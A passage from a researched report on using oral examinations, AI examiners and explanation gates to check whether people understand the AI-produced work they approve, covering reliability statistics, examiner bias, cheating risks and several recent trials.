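| 2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The reliability of a real station can be lower than 0.4. Vaughan and colleagues examined 15 osteopathy students at five ten-minute stations, each with a different case and a different trained examiner. Together, the five stations had a reliability of 0.53, and the researchers calculated that they would need 18 stations, or three hours per student, to reach 0.80. Working backward with the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.18 for a single station. These figures are rough because the study had so few students.

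Asking more questions about the same case would not have solved this. The eleven marks on Vaughan and colleagues' marking sheet were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.88), but a student's total still depended heavily on the station. The formula assumes that errors at different stations are independent, and errors from two common causes are not independent within a single conversation.

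A candidate's result depends partly on which problems the examiners ask about. Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996), in *Content specificity and oral certification examinations*, studied Canada's 1992 oral examinations in internal medicine. Examiners who saw the same performance agreed acceptably well, but the correlation between candidates' morning and afternoon results was only 0.30 to 0.47. The researchers suggest that someone who handles one problem well may handle another badly. Asking about different problems can correct for this, but adding a second examiner in the same room can't, because both examiners see the candidate on the same problem.

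The other cause is the examiner. A harsh examiner who asks all six questions lowers all six marks, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. In Vaughan and colleagues' study, differences between examiners accounted for about 18% of the variation in marks, almost twice as much as differences between students. However, each examiner had only one case, so some may have given lower marks because their case was harder rather than because they were harsher.

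British general practitioners used to take two 20-minute orals, each with a pair of examiners. According to Staudenmann and colleagues, Wass and colleagues calculated in 2003 that the reliability was 0.65 across cases and 0.85 for the pass/fail decision. A pass/fail decision can be more reliable than the scores behind it if few candidates are near the pass mark. Wass and colleagues recommended five orals with one examiner each, which would raise the figures to 0.78 and 0.92. This would take only one more examiner, so it may be better for examiners to work separately than in pairs.

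Researchers disagree about how much it helps to standardize the questions. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found that structured examinations were consistently more reliable than traditional ones, and recommend them. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that reliability depends on how many cases and examiners a candidate meets rather than on standardization. For an oral examination based on patient cases, they list a reliability of 0.50 after one hour, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. A multiple-choice test was only slightly more reliable after one hour, at 0.62. They took each method's figures from a single study, so small differences between methods mean little.

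These positions can be reconciled, because structured examinations often also cover more cases with more examiners, and it is hard to tell which change made them more reliable. Writing core questions in advance takes little effort, so an employer can do that as well as adding cases and examiners. Britain's general practitioners eventually replaced the oral examination with one that uses stations where trained actors play patients. Staudenmann and colleagues attribute such decisions partly to disagreement between examiners.

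Some published reliability figures are too high. Sabqat and colleagues gave 37 medical students two problems each and calculated a reliability of 0.79 for ranking them and 0.70 for judging them against a fixed standard. With six problems, these would rise to 0.92 and 0.79. But only one examiner assessed each student, so the calculation could not separate differences in examiners' leniency from differences in students' ability. The figure for a fixed standard is the relevant one for an employer who wants to know whether someone is competent rather than whether they are better than a colleague.

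Large examining bodies can correct for harsh examiners. Sun, Warner and colleagues (2019) describe how the American Board of Anesthesiology uses a statistical model that adjusts each candidate's score for the severity of their examiners and the difficulty of their tasks. A company with twenty candidates has too little data for this, but it can make sure nobody's result depends on a single examiner.

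How much an employer needs to examine someone depends on the conclusion it wants to draw. A 15-minute viva may be enough to judge whether the manager understands the email analysis, if the questions cover the different parts of the analysis. To judge whether the manager can oversee AI analyses in general, the employer would need several short examinations on different analyses, with different examiners.

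### What oral results predict

An examination can be reliable without being valid. If every examiner rewarded a confident manner, their marks would agree but would not measure understanding. *Oral examination* (2019), a review of medical orals, lists eight advantages that supporters claim, including the chance to probe the depth of a candidate's knowledge, but finds only a few studies supporting them.

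Researchers often test validity by comparing oral results with those from other examinations. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found correlations with written and practical examinations that ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. Warner (2017) presented figures in which anesthesiologists' oral scores correlated at just 0.27 with their earlier written scores. The oral may test abilities that the written examination misses, but the correlation would also be low if the oral scores contained a lot of error. Because candidates have to pass the written examination first, the weakest are missing from the comparison, which lowers the correlation further.

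Evidence that oral results predict how people later do their jobs would be better, but it is rare. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations*, followed 49,278 doctors who began training as anesthesiologists in the United States between 1971 and 2011. The written examination tests knowledge, while the oral examination tests judgment, adaptability and clear explanation in clinical scenarios. By 2014, state medical boards had taken action against the licenses of 2,142 of the doctors, such as by revoking or restricting them.

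Doctors who had passed only the written examination were 3.51 times as likely to face a first action, at any given time, as those who had passed both on the first attempt (confidence interval 2.87 to 4.29). The figure for doctors who had passed neither was 3.60, so passing only the written examination was associated with practically the same risk as passing neither.

This is good evidence that passing the oral reflected something that passing the written examination did not, but it is less clear what. The most common reason for losing or restricting a license was substance use, which has little obvious connection with explaining how to manage a patient. Doctors who never passed the oral also went without board certification, which may have affected where they worked. The Board that runs the examination paid for the study, and several of the researchers were its employees or directors.

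The result also applies to groups rather than individuals. Even among men who never finished their training, the group with the highest risk, about 83% would complete a 30-year career without an action against their license. A certifying examination is also much more thorough than a 15-minute viva with a manager. No comparable study links performance in an office viva to the errors a person later catches in AI work, but an employer could start collecting this evidence by comparing viva results with the number of planted errors each person finds.

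### Fluency mistaken for understanding

Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which doctors' communication scores in a practical examination predicted later complaints against them, even after adjustment for written results. It is reasonable to mark doctors on communication because it is part of their job, but in a check on oversight, good delivery can hide a lack of understanding.

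Bax (2014), in *Oral Exams what works and what does not*, summarizes a study of 40 medical students and six consultant psychiatrists. The students' results were related to how confident they seemed, and what they said was not the main influence. The study was small, but *The validity, reliability, academic integrity and integration of oral assessments*, a systematic review by Nallaya, Gentili and colleagues (2024), raises similar concerns. Clarke and Pearson report that these include the influence of accent, delivery and confidence on examiners' judgments.

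Hurst recommends removing phrases such as "polished delivery" and "unhesitating response" from marking schemes. This is easy to do, but examiners may still favour smooth answers without meaning to. To check for this, a second examiner could mark some examinations from transcripts alone. If confident speakers consistently get lower marks from the second examiner, delivery has probably influenced the first.

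Examiners should be careful when a candidate writes well but speaks badly. The International Center for Academic Integrity advises people who check authorship orally to look for a consistent grasp of the concepts, sources, methods and limitations. The Center treats a gap between the written and spoken work as meaningful only if it is substantial, systematic and more than a difference in communication skill.

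Delivery still matters when it isn't marked because, as Wright and Ji point out, candidates have to speak to show what they understand. This is another reason to offer practice.

### Stammering, second languages and bias

About 1% of adults stammer. Hurst explains that a candidate who pauses for a long time may be physically blocked from speaking, and that an examiner could mistake the pause for ignorance or for secretly reading a script. The usual adjustment of 25% more time does not remove the block or the pressure of performing. Excusing the candidate from the examination isn't a good solution either, because it signals low expectations.

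Hurst suggests a recorded presentation followed by written questions and answers, which need not happen live. The candidate could then ask an AI assistant for the answers, which weakens the format as a check on overreliance. A live typed conversation in a supervised room avoids this and still allows follow-up questions. Some people who stammer will prefer to speak, with an examiner who waits and does not finish their sentences, so the employer should ask them which they prefer.

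For people working in a second language, an oral examination can be easier than an essay. The Sydney teachers note that students only need to get their ideas across in conversation, without perfect grammar, and that the examiner can immediately ask about anything unclear. But results from the British general practitioners' examination give reason for caution. *Oral examinations* (Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1995 study in which Asian doctors who had trained abroad did less well than other groups, though British Asian doctors did not. The overseas doctors failed the written examination more often, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But among candidates who reached the oral, ethnic minority doctors from overseas also did worse. The paper examines how differences in talk and self-presentation can lead to negative assessments.

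Examiners can reduce the problem by asking one short question at a time, avoiding idioms and letting candidates point, draw or calculate. If an answer sounds wrong, the examiner should ask the candidate to apply it. A manager who says that the email "has no effect" may mean that the analysis does not prove an effect, and asking what they would tell the finance director should make clear what they meant.

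What examiners already know about a candidate may also bias them. In the study by Vaughan and colleagues, the examiners taught on the students' program, and the researchers suspect that this familiarity affected the marks. In an office, the candidate's manager may be similarly biased and may also want the work approved quickly, so at least one examiner should come from another team. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that racial disparities in grades narrowed after standardization, and that women sometimes scored lower because of bias, though less so in structured examinations. An employer can compare pass rates between groups and between examiners, but in a small company a large difference may be due to chance.

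### Cheating and live AI help

Candidates who take the examination in the morning can tell the afternoon's candidates what to expect. The Sydney examiners draw a different set of questions from their bank for each student. This makes leaks less useful, but some sets can be harder than others, so the examiners should match the questions for difficulty. Follow-up questions are harder to leak because they depend on the candidate's answers.

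Remote examinations are more vulnerable to cheating because an AI assistant can now transcribe the examiner's question and, within seconds, display an answer for the candidate to read aloud. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found no significant difference in scores or pass rates between virtual and in-person examinations, but the pandemic prompted much of that research, so it is weak evidence about candidates who have today's AI assistants. *Leveraging Oral Assessments to Enhance Learning and Integrity in Teaching Data Analytics* (2024) describes oral assessments used alongside project work and acknowledges that they cannot completely prevent cheating.

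Church and colleagues considered the same risk in typed examinations with an AI examiner, where a student could paste in answers from another AI. They recommend holding these examinations in a supervised room with secure computers. A remote employee could similarly go to the nearest office, where a colleague can supervise while the examiner asks questions by video.

If nobody can supervise a remote candidate in person, the examiner can ask the candidate to share their screen and point the camera at the desk, but a phone or an earpiece may remain out of sight. The examiner can also ask the candidate to mark up a chart or correct a formula on the shared screen, which is harder to do by reading an assistant's answer aloud, though a fast assistant may still help. The result of an unsupervised remote examination is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in person, even if nothing looks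 wrong.

A candidate's manner is poor evidence of cheating. Someone who pauses before every answer, looks away from the camera or speaks in an oddly formal way may be reading from a screen, but may also be nervous, have a stammer or be translating in their head. An examiner who suspects a candidate had help during the examination should arrange a second one in person, with new questions, before accusing them.

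## Examining many people with few examiners

A company that gives each of 200 managers one 15-minute oral exam needs 50 hours of examiner time, and several times as much if it wants to judge their general skill. At the workshop Akbar and colleagues describe, computing teachers' most consistent objection to oral assessment was that it is hard to scale.

Oral examinations also take more staff time than the questioning alone. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute orals. The conversations add up to about 105 hours, but the staff spent about 180. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a teacher who needed 20 hours for 40 students.

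One examiner can examine a large class orally. Jason Linn, a history lecturer at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), wrote in Faculty Focus, a website for college teachers, about giving 71 oral exams in 12 days. Most lasted 20 minutes, for a total of about 24 hours of conversation. Six students did not turn up. Linn admits that students' smiles and grimaces inflated his early grades, and that he needed a few dozen exams before he could see finer differences between answers. The students he saw first therefore had an advantage, which an examiner can reduce by re-marking the first few candidates at the end.

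Universities can recover some of the time oral exams take by grading the oral defense instead of the written work, as Schaffer does at Cornell. The University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* compares a ten-minute conversation with the 15 minutes or more it typically takes to mark a 3,000-word report. Employers save less because nobody grades their employees' reports, although an oral defense could replace part of a manager's ordinary review.

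### Examining people in groups

Lorena Barba and Laura Stegner, who teach engineering at George Washington University, examined 58 students in two days by seeing five or six at a time. As *The Conversational Exam* explains, the students sat around a table with their laptops and shared their screens. Each drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud, and had two minutes to write the code while explaining it. In a second round, each had three minutes for a harder question. Students could ask an AI assistant to explain an error message but not to write code.

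The lead instructor asked the questions, a second instructor marked the answers and watched the screens, and a teaching assistant kept time. They had prepared 60 questions, each with a sheet containing the solution, a hint, a harder follow-up and a simpler version for anyone who got stuck. This preparation took a lot of work, but it let them post grades within hours of the last session.

The format shortened the examination period by days but saved little staff time. Ten half-hour sessions with three staff in each come to 15 staff hours, or about 15 minutes of staff time per student, and each student answered questions for only about five minutes.

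| Examination | Candidates | Questioning per candidate | Staff time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computing, two short orals | 628 | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Cal Poly history, one-on-one | 71 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| University of Sydney, one-on-one | Over 400 | 10 minutes | 13 to 21 minutes |
| *The Conversational Exam*, groups of five or six | 58 | About 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

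The Sydney range assumes that three or four examiners worked four to five hours a day for seven days. The last three rows leave out the time staff spent writing questions and training.

Some students who answered badly complained that random questions were unfair. Extra time for students with disabilities was also awkward in a group. The instructors first gave it discreetly, by watching those students for a minute or two after the timer ran out, but one student wanted to see the extra time. For the second exam, the instructors agreed with each of these students on a visible timer.

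In an office, a group examination would also expose poor answers to colleagues, perhaps including the person's subordinates. The format suits a test of general skill better than a defense of individual work, which would make colleagues sit through questions about reports they have never read. For example, each member of a marketing team could get a different short analysis with a fault in it. Five minutes is too little to justify failing anyone, but it can show who needs a longer examination in private.

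### Examining a random sample of work

An employer can also save time by asking about only a few of the pieces of work each person has accepted. Suppose a manager understands 70% of the AI work they accept, and an examiner picks five pieces at random. The chance that the manager understands all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The manager therefore has an 83% chance of failing on at least one sampled piece. If the manager accepts 200 pieces a year and each takes ten minutes to discuss, discussing the sample takes 50 minutes, while discussing all 200 would take about 33 hours.

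| Share of work understood | Passes 3 pieces | Passes 5 pieces | Passes 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The formula assumes the manager has accepted many pieces. If there are only 20 and the manager understands 14, the chance of passing an examination on five of them falls to 13%, because each understood piece the examiner draws leaves a smaller share of understood pieces among the rest.

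Examining people on five pieces is enough to expose most of those who understand only half of what they accept. Five is too few to confirm a high standard, because someone who understands 90% would pass on all five more often than not, and would still have a 5% chance of passing on 28 in a row.

The examiner has to choose pieces of work at random to draw a conclusion about the work they did not ask about. If managers nominate their own pieces, or know that the examiner always asks about the quarterly board report, the sample will contain the work they know best. An employer can examine risky work more often by sampling it separately, but must then adjust for the higher sampling rate when estimating how much of their work someone understands overall.

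The choice also has to stay secret until the manager has accepted the work. A manager who expects questions about Tuesday's forecast can study it on Monday night, and the examination will then measure how well they prepare. Candidates should still know that any recent piece may come up. The pieces should be recent and the examination should follow soon after the draw, or the examiner may mistake forgetting for a failure to understand.

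Failing on one piece is fairly good evidence that the manager accepted it without understanding it, but weak evidence about their other work. Someone who understands 70% of their work has a 36% chance of failing on exactly one of five pieces, and someone who understands 90% has a 33% chance, so this result barely distinguishes between them.

Examiners' mistakes add to the uncertainty. If an examiner wrongly fails one good answer in ten, a manager who understands everything still has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five pieces. A single failure is therefore a reason to correct that piece and draw more, rather than to declare the manager unfit.

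If the employer only wants to know how a whole department is doing, examining each person on one piece of work may be enough. With 50 people and a true figure of 70%, the estimate would usually fall between 57% and 83%. At ten minutes each, the examinations would take about eight hours, but the employer would learn very little about any individual.

### An AI examiner at New York University

Ipeirotis and Rizakos used an AI voice agent to conduct the final examination in their Stern course. They examined 36 students in fall 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took the examination at home, at any time within nine days, and recorded themselves on a webcam.

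The conversation has three stages, each with its own AI agent. The first agent checks the student's identity. The second has a summary of the student's project and asks about the decisions behind it. For instance, it may ask whether a false positive or a false negative would be worse, and then how that mistake would affect a user. The third discusses one of eight business cases from the course. None of the agents can see the slides or code the student submitted, so they cannot ask about a particular figure.

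Three AI models from different companies, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, then mark the transcript separately. They award up to four points for each of five qualities, such as problem framing and experimentation, and quote evidence for each mark. Each model then receives the other two models' marks and reasons, with the names removed, and either revises its own marks or justifies keeping them. In one case, a model lowered a mark because another pointed out that the student never considered the project's second-order effects. Finally, Claude acts as chair and sets a grade out of 20.

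| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AI marking cost per student | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| All three models gave the same mark, before revision | 29% | 49% |
| All three models gave the same mark, after revision | 74% | 86% |
| Agent's questions that combined several questions | 31% | 11% |
| Students who found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
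| Students who felt it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |

Marking cost more in spring mainly because the chair was a more expensive model. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent. Beyond the subscription's allowance, a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40, including marking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders at $25 an hour would have cost about $750 for the fall class, or $21 per student. Writing the questions and marking scheme also took four to eight hours, as it might for any examination. The AI figures leave out engineering work and the time staff spent supervising and checking.

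The fall examination had several faults. The agent often asked three or four questions at once, and when students asked it to repeat a question, it changed the wording and sometimes the meaning. It also interrupted after five seconds of silence to ask whether they were still there. The instructors had cloned its voice from a professor's conference speech, and students found it aggressive, with one asking them to make it "less mean."

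The agent was also bad at choosing cases at random, which it had been instructed to do. It picked a case about the property company Zillow in six of the first seven examinations. After the instructors removed that case, it picked one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. Students could have warned each other what to expect. An employer who samples work at random should use a random number generator, not an AI model, to choose it.

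For spring, the instructors used ordinary code to select the cases, switched to a calmer voice and added a program that caught most of the combined questions. They also raised the silence limit to 15 seconds, but the agent still interrupted students who were thinking. These changes may explain why students' ratings improved, though the two classes could also have differed in other ways.

Even in spring, 53% of the students who answered the survey preferred a written exam, 25% preferred an oral exam with an AI examiner and 19% preferred one with a human examiner. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) quotes a student from the fall class who found it awkward to talk to "pretty much a blank screen". Some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than other exams, while an international student struggled to put thoughts into English under pressure.

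### AI examiners elsewhere

Socratic Mind, an AI examiner from a team based mainly at Georgia Tech, asks students questions set by their instructor and adapts its follow-ups to their answers. About 600 computing and business students took part in its pilot and could speak or type their answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos note that humans still did the grading. According to the team's 2025 presentation to OLC, an online-learning association, about two-thirds of the students who answered a survey preferred it to conventional quiz questions, and more than three-quarters felt they understood the material better afterwards. The experiments with programmers showed that feeling you understand something is weak evidence that you do. When instructors later offered Socratic Mind to 579 students for extra credit, 147 never tried it, according to Sarne and colleagues.

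Sarne and colleagues' own system comes closer to what an employer needs, because it questions people about the work they submitted. They used it in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where students could write their programs with AI. In a 16-minute typed conversation, the AI examiner asks three questions about specific lines of the student's code. It makes the next question harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one. The 247 students took 546 examinations in total, at an average cost of no more than $1.37 each.

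Students typed their answers on locked-down computers in an unstaffed room with cameras. The instructor watched about five minutes from each hour of video, at double speed, so supervision took less than a minute per examination.

The examination scores hardly correlated with the AI's marks for the quality of the same code (−0.07), but correlated moderately with students' grade averages (0.42). This suggests that the examination measured something that was not apparent from the finished code. It may have been understanding of the code, or it may have been skill at writing explanations, which would also tend to go with higher grades. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the scores with human examiners' marks.

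The pass mark also needs to be set carefully. One student could not explain a command that ends a loop in their own program, wrongly said that the loop kept running, and then asked for a different question because they had not written that line. The system still gave the student 69 out of 100.

### Whether agreement shows that the marks are right

The three models at NYU agreed much more after reading each other's marks. Human examiners who confer before marking also appear to agree more than they really do, so the models' agreement before revision, which was much lower, is a fairer measure of how consistently they judge students. In fall, Gemini gave an average mark of 16.3 out of 20, and Claude gave 13.0.

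Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that agreement does not show that the grades are correct. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the fall examinations, and the instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. The stricter models may have been right, but the instructor was no longer an independent check on them after reading their arguments.

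Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the models' errors, k models are worth this many independent ones:

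effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right almost every time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

If errors in marking were equally correlated, NYU's three models would be worth about 1.7 independent markers. That figure is only illustrative, because judging sentences differs from marking transcripts and several of Kohli's models were older. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten other models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families or changing the style of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

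NYU's rule sends a transcript to a human when the three grading models still disagree by more than a set amount, which in spring applied to one student in 37. The rule cannot catch a mistake that all three models make, so an employer should also have people mark some randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the AI's marks. If the AI gets one transcript in ten badly wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of these.

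The Bar-Ilan course shows how widely a single AI error can spread. The staff had given students a file with a fault in it, and the AI that reviewed the code deducted points for that fault in 148 of 216 reviews. Appeals revealed the error, and the staff then corrected everyone's marks. Students also filed five appeals against their marks in the examination itself, and the teaching assistants upheld all five, but it is not known how many wrong marks went unchallenged.

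Challen and Zilles tested their AI examiner more thoroughly before using it, but it was still too generous. They tried the typed examination in a class of 11 at the University of Illinois, at a median cost of $0.27 per attempt. Before that, they tested it on AI-simulated students who either knew a set amount or tried to trick the examiner. The topic was an invented scientific procedure, so the simulated students could not use knowledge they were not supposed to have. The examiner gave every simulated student the intended grade.

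After the course, a different AI model re-marked 40 real transcripts and gave the same grade in only 35% of cases. The original examiner had given 20 attempts the top grade, but the second model gave it to two. The original examiner was also stricter when it read finished transcripts, so the problem was mostly with marking during the conversation. It had given students credit for ideas it had drawn out of them with detailed follow-up questions. The tests with simulated students had not checked for this. Challen and Zilles now plan to base the final grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

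Human marks are also an imperfect standard, since Challen and Zilles agreed on the grade for only six of the ten transcripts they both marked. Comparing the AI with several people is a better check. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) reports that a model's scores for clinical conversations had a correlation of 0.76 with the human raters' consensus, placing it among the better individual raters. The researchers chose that model partly because it did well on the same conversations, so the figure may be slightly too high.

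### When AI decides who may oversee AI

An AI examiner may also make the same mistakes that the candidate is supposed to catch. Suppose the model that wrote the email analysis also examines the marketing manager. If it misses the difference between customers who open emails and customers who ignore them, it may pass a manager who defends the $20 figure and fail one who rejects it. An AI examiner is therefore least able to recognize a good overseer when the AI is wrong, which is when the company most needs human oversight.

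Managers may also practice with the same model that will examine them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a student who rehearses until they can answer any follow-up has learned the material. Their argument is convincing only if the examiner rewards correct answers. Otherwise, managers may learn the model's reasoning, including its mistakes, and the company will have certified overseers who miss the same errors the AI misses.

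Using another company's model as the examiner helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies share many errors. Having human experts decide what counts as a correct answer is safer. They can write the core questions, plant errors they have verified, and list the points that a good answer must contain. An AI examiner can then ask the questions and compare the answers with that list, so the assessment depends less on the AI's own judgment of the work. People should also review the transcript before anyone loses the right to approve AI work.

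People who review AI-written marks need to keep examining candidates themselves. Otherwise, like Bainbridge's operators, they could lose the ability to tell when those marks are wrong. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also observe that a human examiner may notice by the third or fourth conversation that a whole class is weak on a topic. They discovered that a class was weak at designing experiments only when they analyzed the AI's scores afterwards. A company could give a random tenth of its examinations to human examiners, which would keep them in practice and provide conversations that no AI has influenced.

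## Requiring an explanation before AI work is accepted

A company that examines a manager after acting on an AI-written analysis may discover a misunderstanding too late to prevent the damage. An explanation gate requires people to explain AI work before it is accepted. This stops people who don't understand the work from getting it accepted, and it may also teach them, because they have to learn the work well enough to explain it.

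### How answering questions can teach

Self-explanation is psychologists' term for explaining material to yourself in your own words. *ExplainRoute* (2026), a paper on programming tutors, summarizes research in which people who did this drew more inferences and corrected more of their mistaken ideas than people who only studied the material. The benefit came from producing an explanation, not just from reading a correct one. This matters because AI assistants can supply a fluent explanation of anything they write. A marketing manager may accept the statement that a figure "serves as a baseline", but notice a gap in their understanding when asked what it is a baseline for.

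*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) cites two well-known studies of how explaining affects learning. Chi and colleagues found that students who explained ideas to themselves while studying did better on tests, partly because they noticed what they didn't know. McEldoon and colleagues found that prompting students to explain mathematics problems improved their understanding of the concepts more than extra practice did.

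Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking it up. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) draws on Robert Bjork's idea of "desirable difficulties", that people remember things longer if they have had to retrieve and reformulate them. A manager who explains an analysis while looking at it gets little retrieval practice. An examiner can provide more by asking the manager to put the analysis away and explain its conclusions and the reasons for them.

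### Expecting a test

People may also learn more because they know questions are coming. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, studied this in students who copied patterns of everyday objects on a tablet by dragging images into place. The students couldn't see the original and their copy at the same time, so they could either memorize several images at a time or keep going back to look. Going back often is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to hold information instead of remembering it.

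In one experiment with 172 students, half chose how often to look and the other half had to look again for every image. Half of each group knew that a memory test would follow. The table gives the average number of images, out of 12, that the students later put back in the right place.

| | Did not expect a test | Expected a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chose how often to look | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Had to look again for every image | 1.84 | 4.18 |

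Among students who had to look every time, those who expected the test placed more than twice as many images correctly as those who did not. They did nearly as well as the students who had chosen freely, so expecting the test removed most of the memory loss from offloading. They still recognized slightly fewer of the images.

An announced viva might have a similar effect, but the extra learning took time, which an employee with a deadline may not have. The students who had to look every time spent 45 seconds on each pattern if they expected a test and 35 seconds if they did not.

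The warning also made no clear difference to students who chose how often to look, and they did not look less often. In an earlier experiment with eight images per pattern, the warning did help such students, who placed about one more image correctly. Employees who decide how much to rely on an AI assistant are more like these students, so it is uncertain how much a warning would help them. The students also had to handle every image to finish the task, whereas an employee can accept a page of AI work without reading it. Remembering where an image was is also much simpler than understanding an analysis.

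### A trial of an explanation gate

An explanation gate does not depend on people choosing to prepare. Sankaranarayanan tested one with 78 novice programmers, all students or recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had not used React, a toolkit for building web pages, professionally. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a website that let students choose courses and warned them if two overlapped.

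Sankaranarayanan randomly divided the participants into three groups of 26. One group worked without AI. Another could freely use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, in an editor that inserted the model's code with one click. The third group had the same assistant, but a gate blocked any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters until the participant had explained the code.

To pass the gate, participants had to explain the "causal logic" of the code and how it handled state updates. A program's state is the information it currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has chosen. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on a version of the SOLO scale. Passing required at least a 3, which meant saying why the code worked and how its parts affected each other. If the explanation scored lower, GPT-4o generated two or three guiding questions that didn't give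 away the answer, and the participant tried again.

For example, "I added a button so that when you click it the course is added" would score 1, because it describes only what the user sees. A passing explanation might be that the program waits for the database to confirm the new course before updating the list, so that the screen always matches the stored data.

On average, participants encountered the gate 6.6 times, about once every ten minutes, and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it. In 62% of the rejected explanations, participants repeated their request to the AI or the names in the code without saying what caused what.

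Immediately afterwards, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and added a bug to each participant's program. The program now showed a new course without waiting for the server to confirm it, and left the course on the screen if the request failed. A course could therefore appear on the list and then vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

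| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Average score on automatic tests of the website | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

The gate made building with AI about a third slower, but the share of participants who repaired the fault was 38 percentage points higher among those who had to explain the code than among those who used AI freely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 14 to 63 points (both figures are calculated here from the published counts), so the gate probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

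The gated group's repair rate was 8 points lower than the no-AI group's. The same calculation gives a range from 33 points lower to 18 points higher, so the trial does not show whether the gate fully made up for delegating the work. The paper reports an overall chi-square of 13.8, but its counts give 12.7. The differences among the three groups are statistically significant with either value.

Six of the 26 participants who could accept Claude's code without explaining it still repaired the fault. They had asked Claude an average of 4.2 questions about its code, compared with 0.4 for the other twenty. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants chose how to work, so better programmers may have asked more questions.

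### Doubts about the trial

The gate always asked about state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. The sample answers that Sankaranarayanan used to set the scoring matched the fault even more closely. The sample for a score of 3 mentioned waiting for the database, the sample for a score of 5 mentioned undoing the change if the request failed, and the fault removed exactly those two features. Among the gated participants who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

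The trial is therefore good evidence that a gate can teach people what its questions cover, but weak evidence that it teaches them about the rest of the work. A better test would include several planted faults, some in parts of the program that the questions did not cover, such as the search function.

The repair task also came immediately afterwards, so the trial did not test what participants would remember a month later. The fault was a change to code they had just added, so those who had read the code closely could look for what was missing. Oertel and colleagues' participants had the same advantage, which overseers rarely have.

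Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that delay alone may explain part of the gain. In Grinschgl and colleagues' first experiment, some students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original pattern. They looked less often and later placed 7.1 of the 12 images correctly in a surprise test, compared with 5.9 for students who did not have to wait. To separate the effect of explaining from that of delay, the gate trial would have needed another group that spent extra time with the code but did not have to explain it.

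The guiding questions may also have helped. Participants most often passed on their second attempt, after one round of feedback. An employer who collects written explanations without giving feedback on them may therefore see a smaller benefit.

The gated group is also hard to compare with the group that worked without AI. The group without AI had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, and the paper reports a working course-selection function only for the two groups with AI. Some participants without AI may therefore have been repairing rather different programs.

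All the participants were novices, and Sankaranarayanan notes that a gate might burden experts without helping them. Today's AI agents also write much more code at a time than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Stopping at every two-line insertion would be impractical, so an employer would have to ask for an explanation after a larger piece of work, and that explanation would cover less of the detail. Even in the trial, 72% of those who used the gate said that at first they found it annoying or an obstacle.

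The paper sums up its results as "epistemic debt" (a term close in meaning to comprehension debt), calculated by subtracting each group's repair rate from its average score on the website tests. This gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points for free use of AI and 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6 points with the gate. The repair rates are more informative on their own, because the test score measures how well the average website worked, while the repair rate is the share of people who fixed one fault. With an easier fault, the "debt" would have been smaller even if nobody's understanding had been better. The group without AI had a debt of −4 points, which has no clear meaning.

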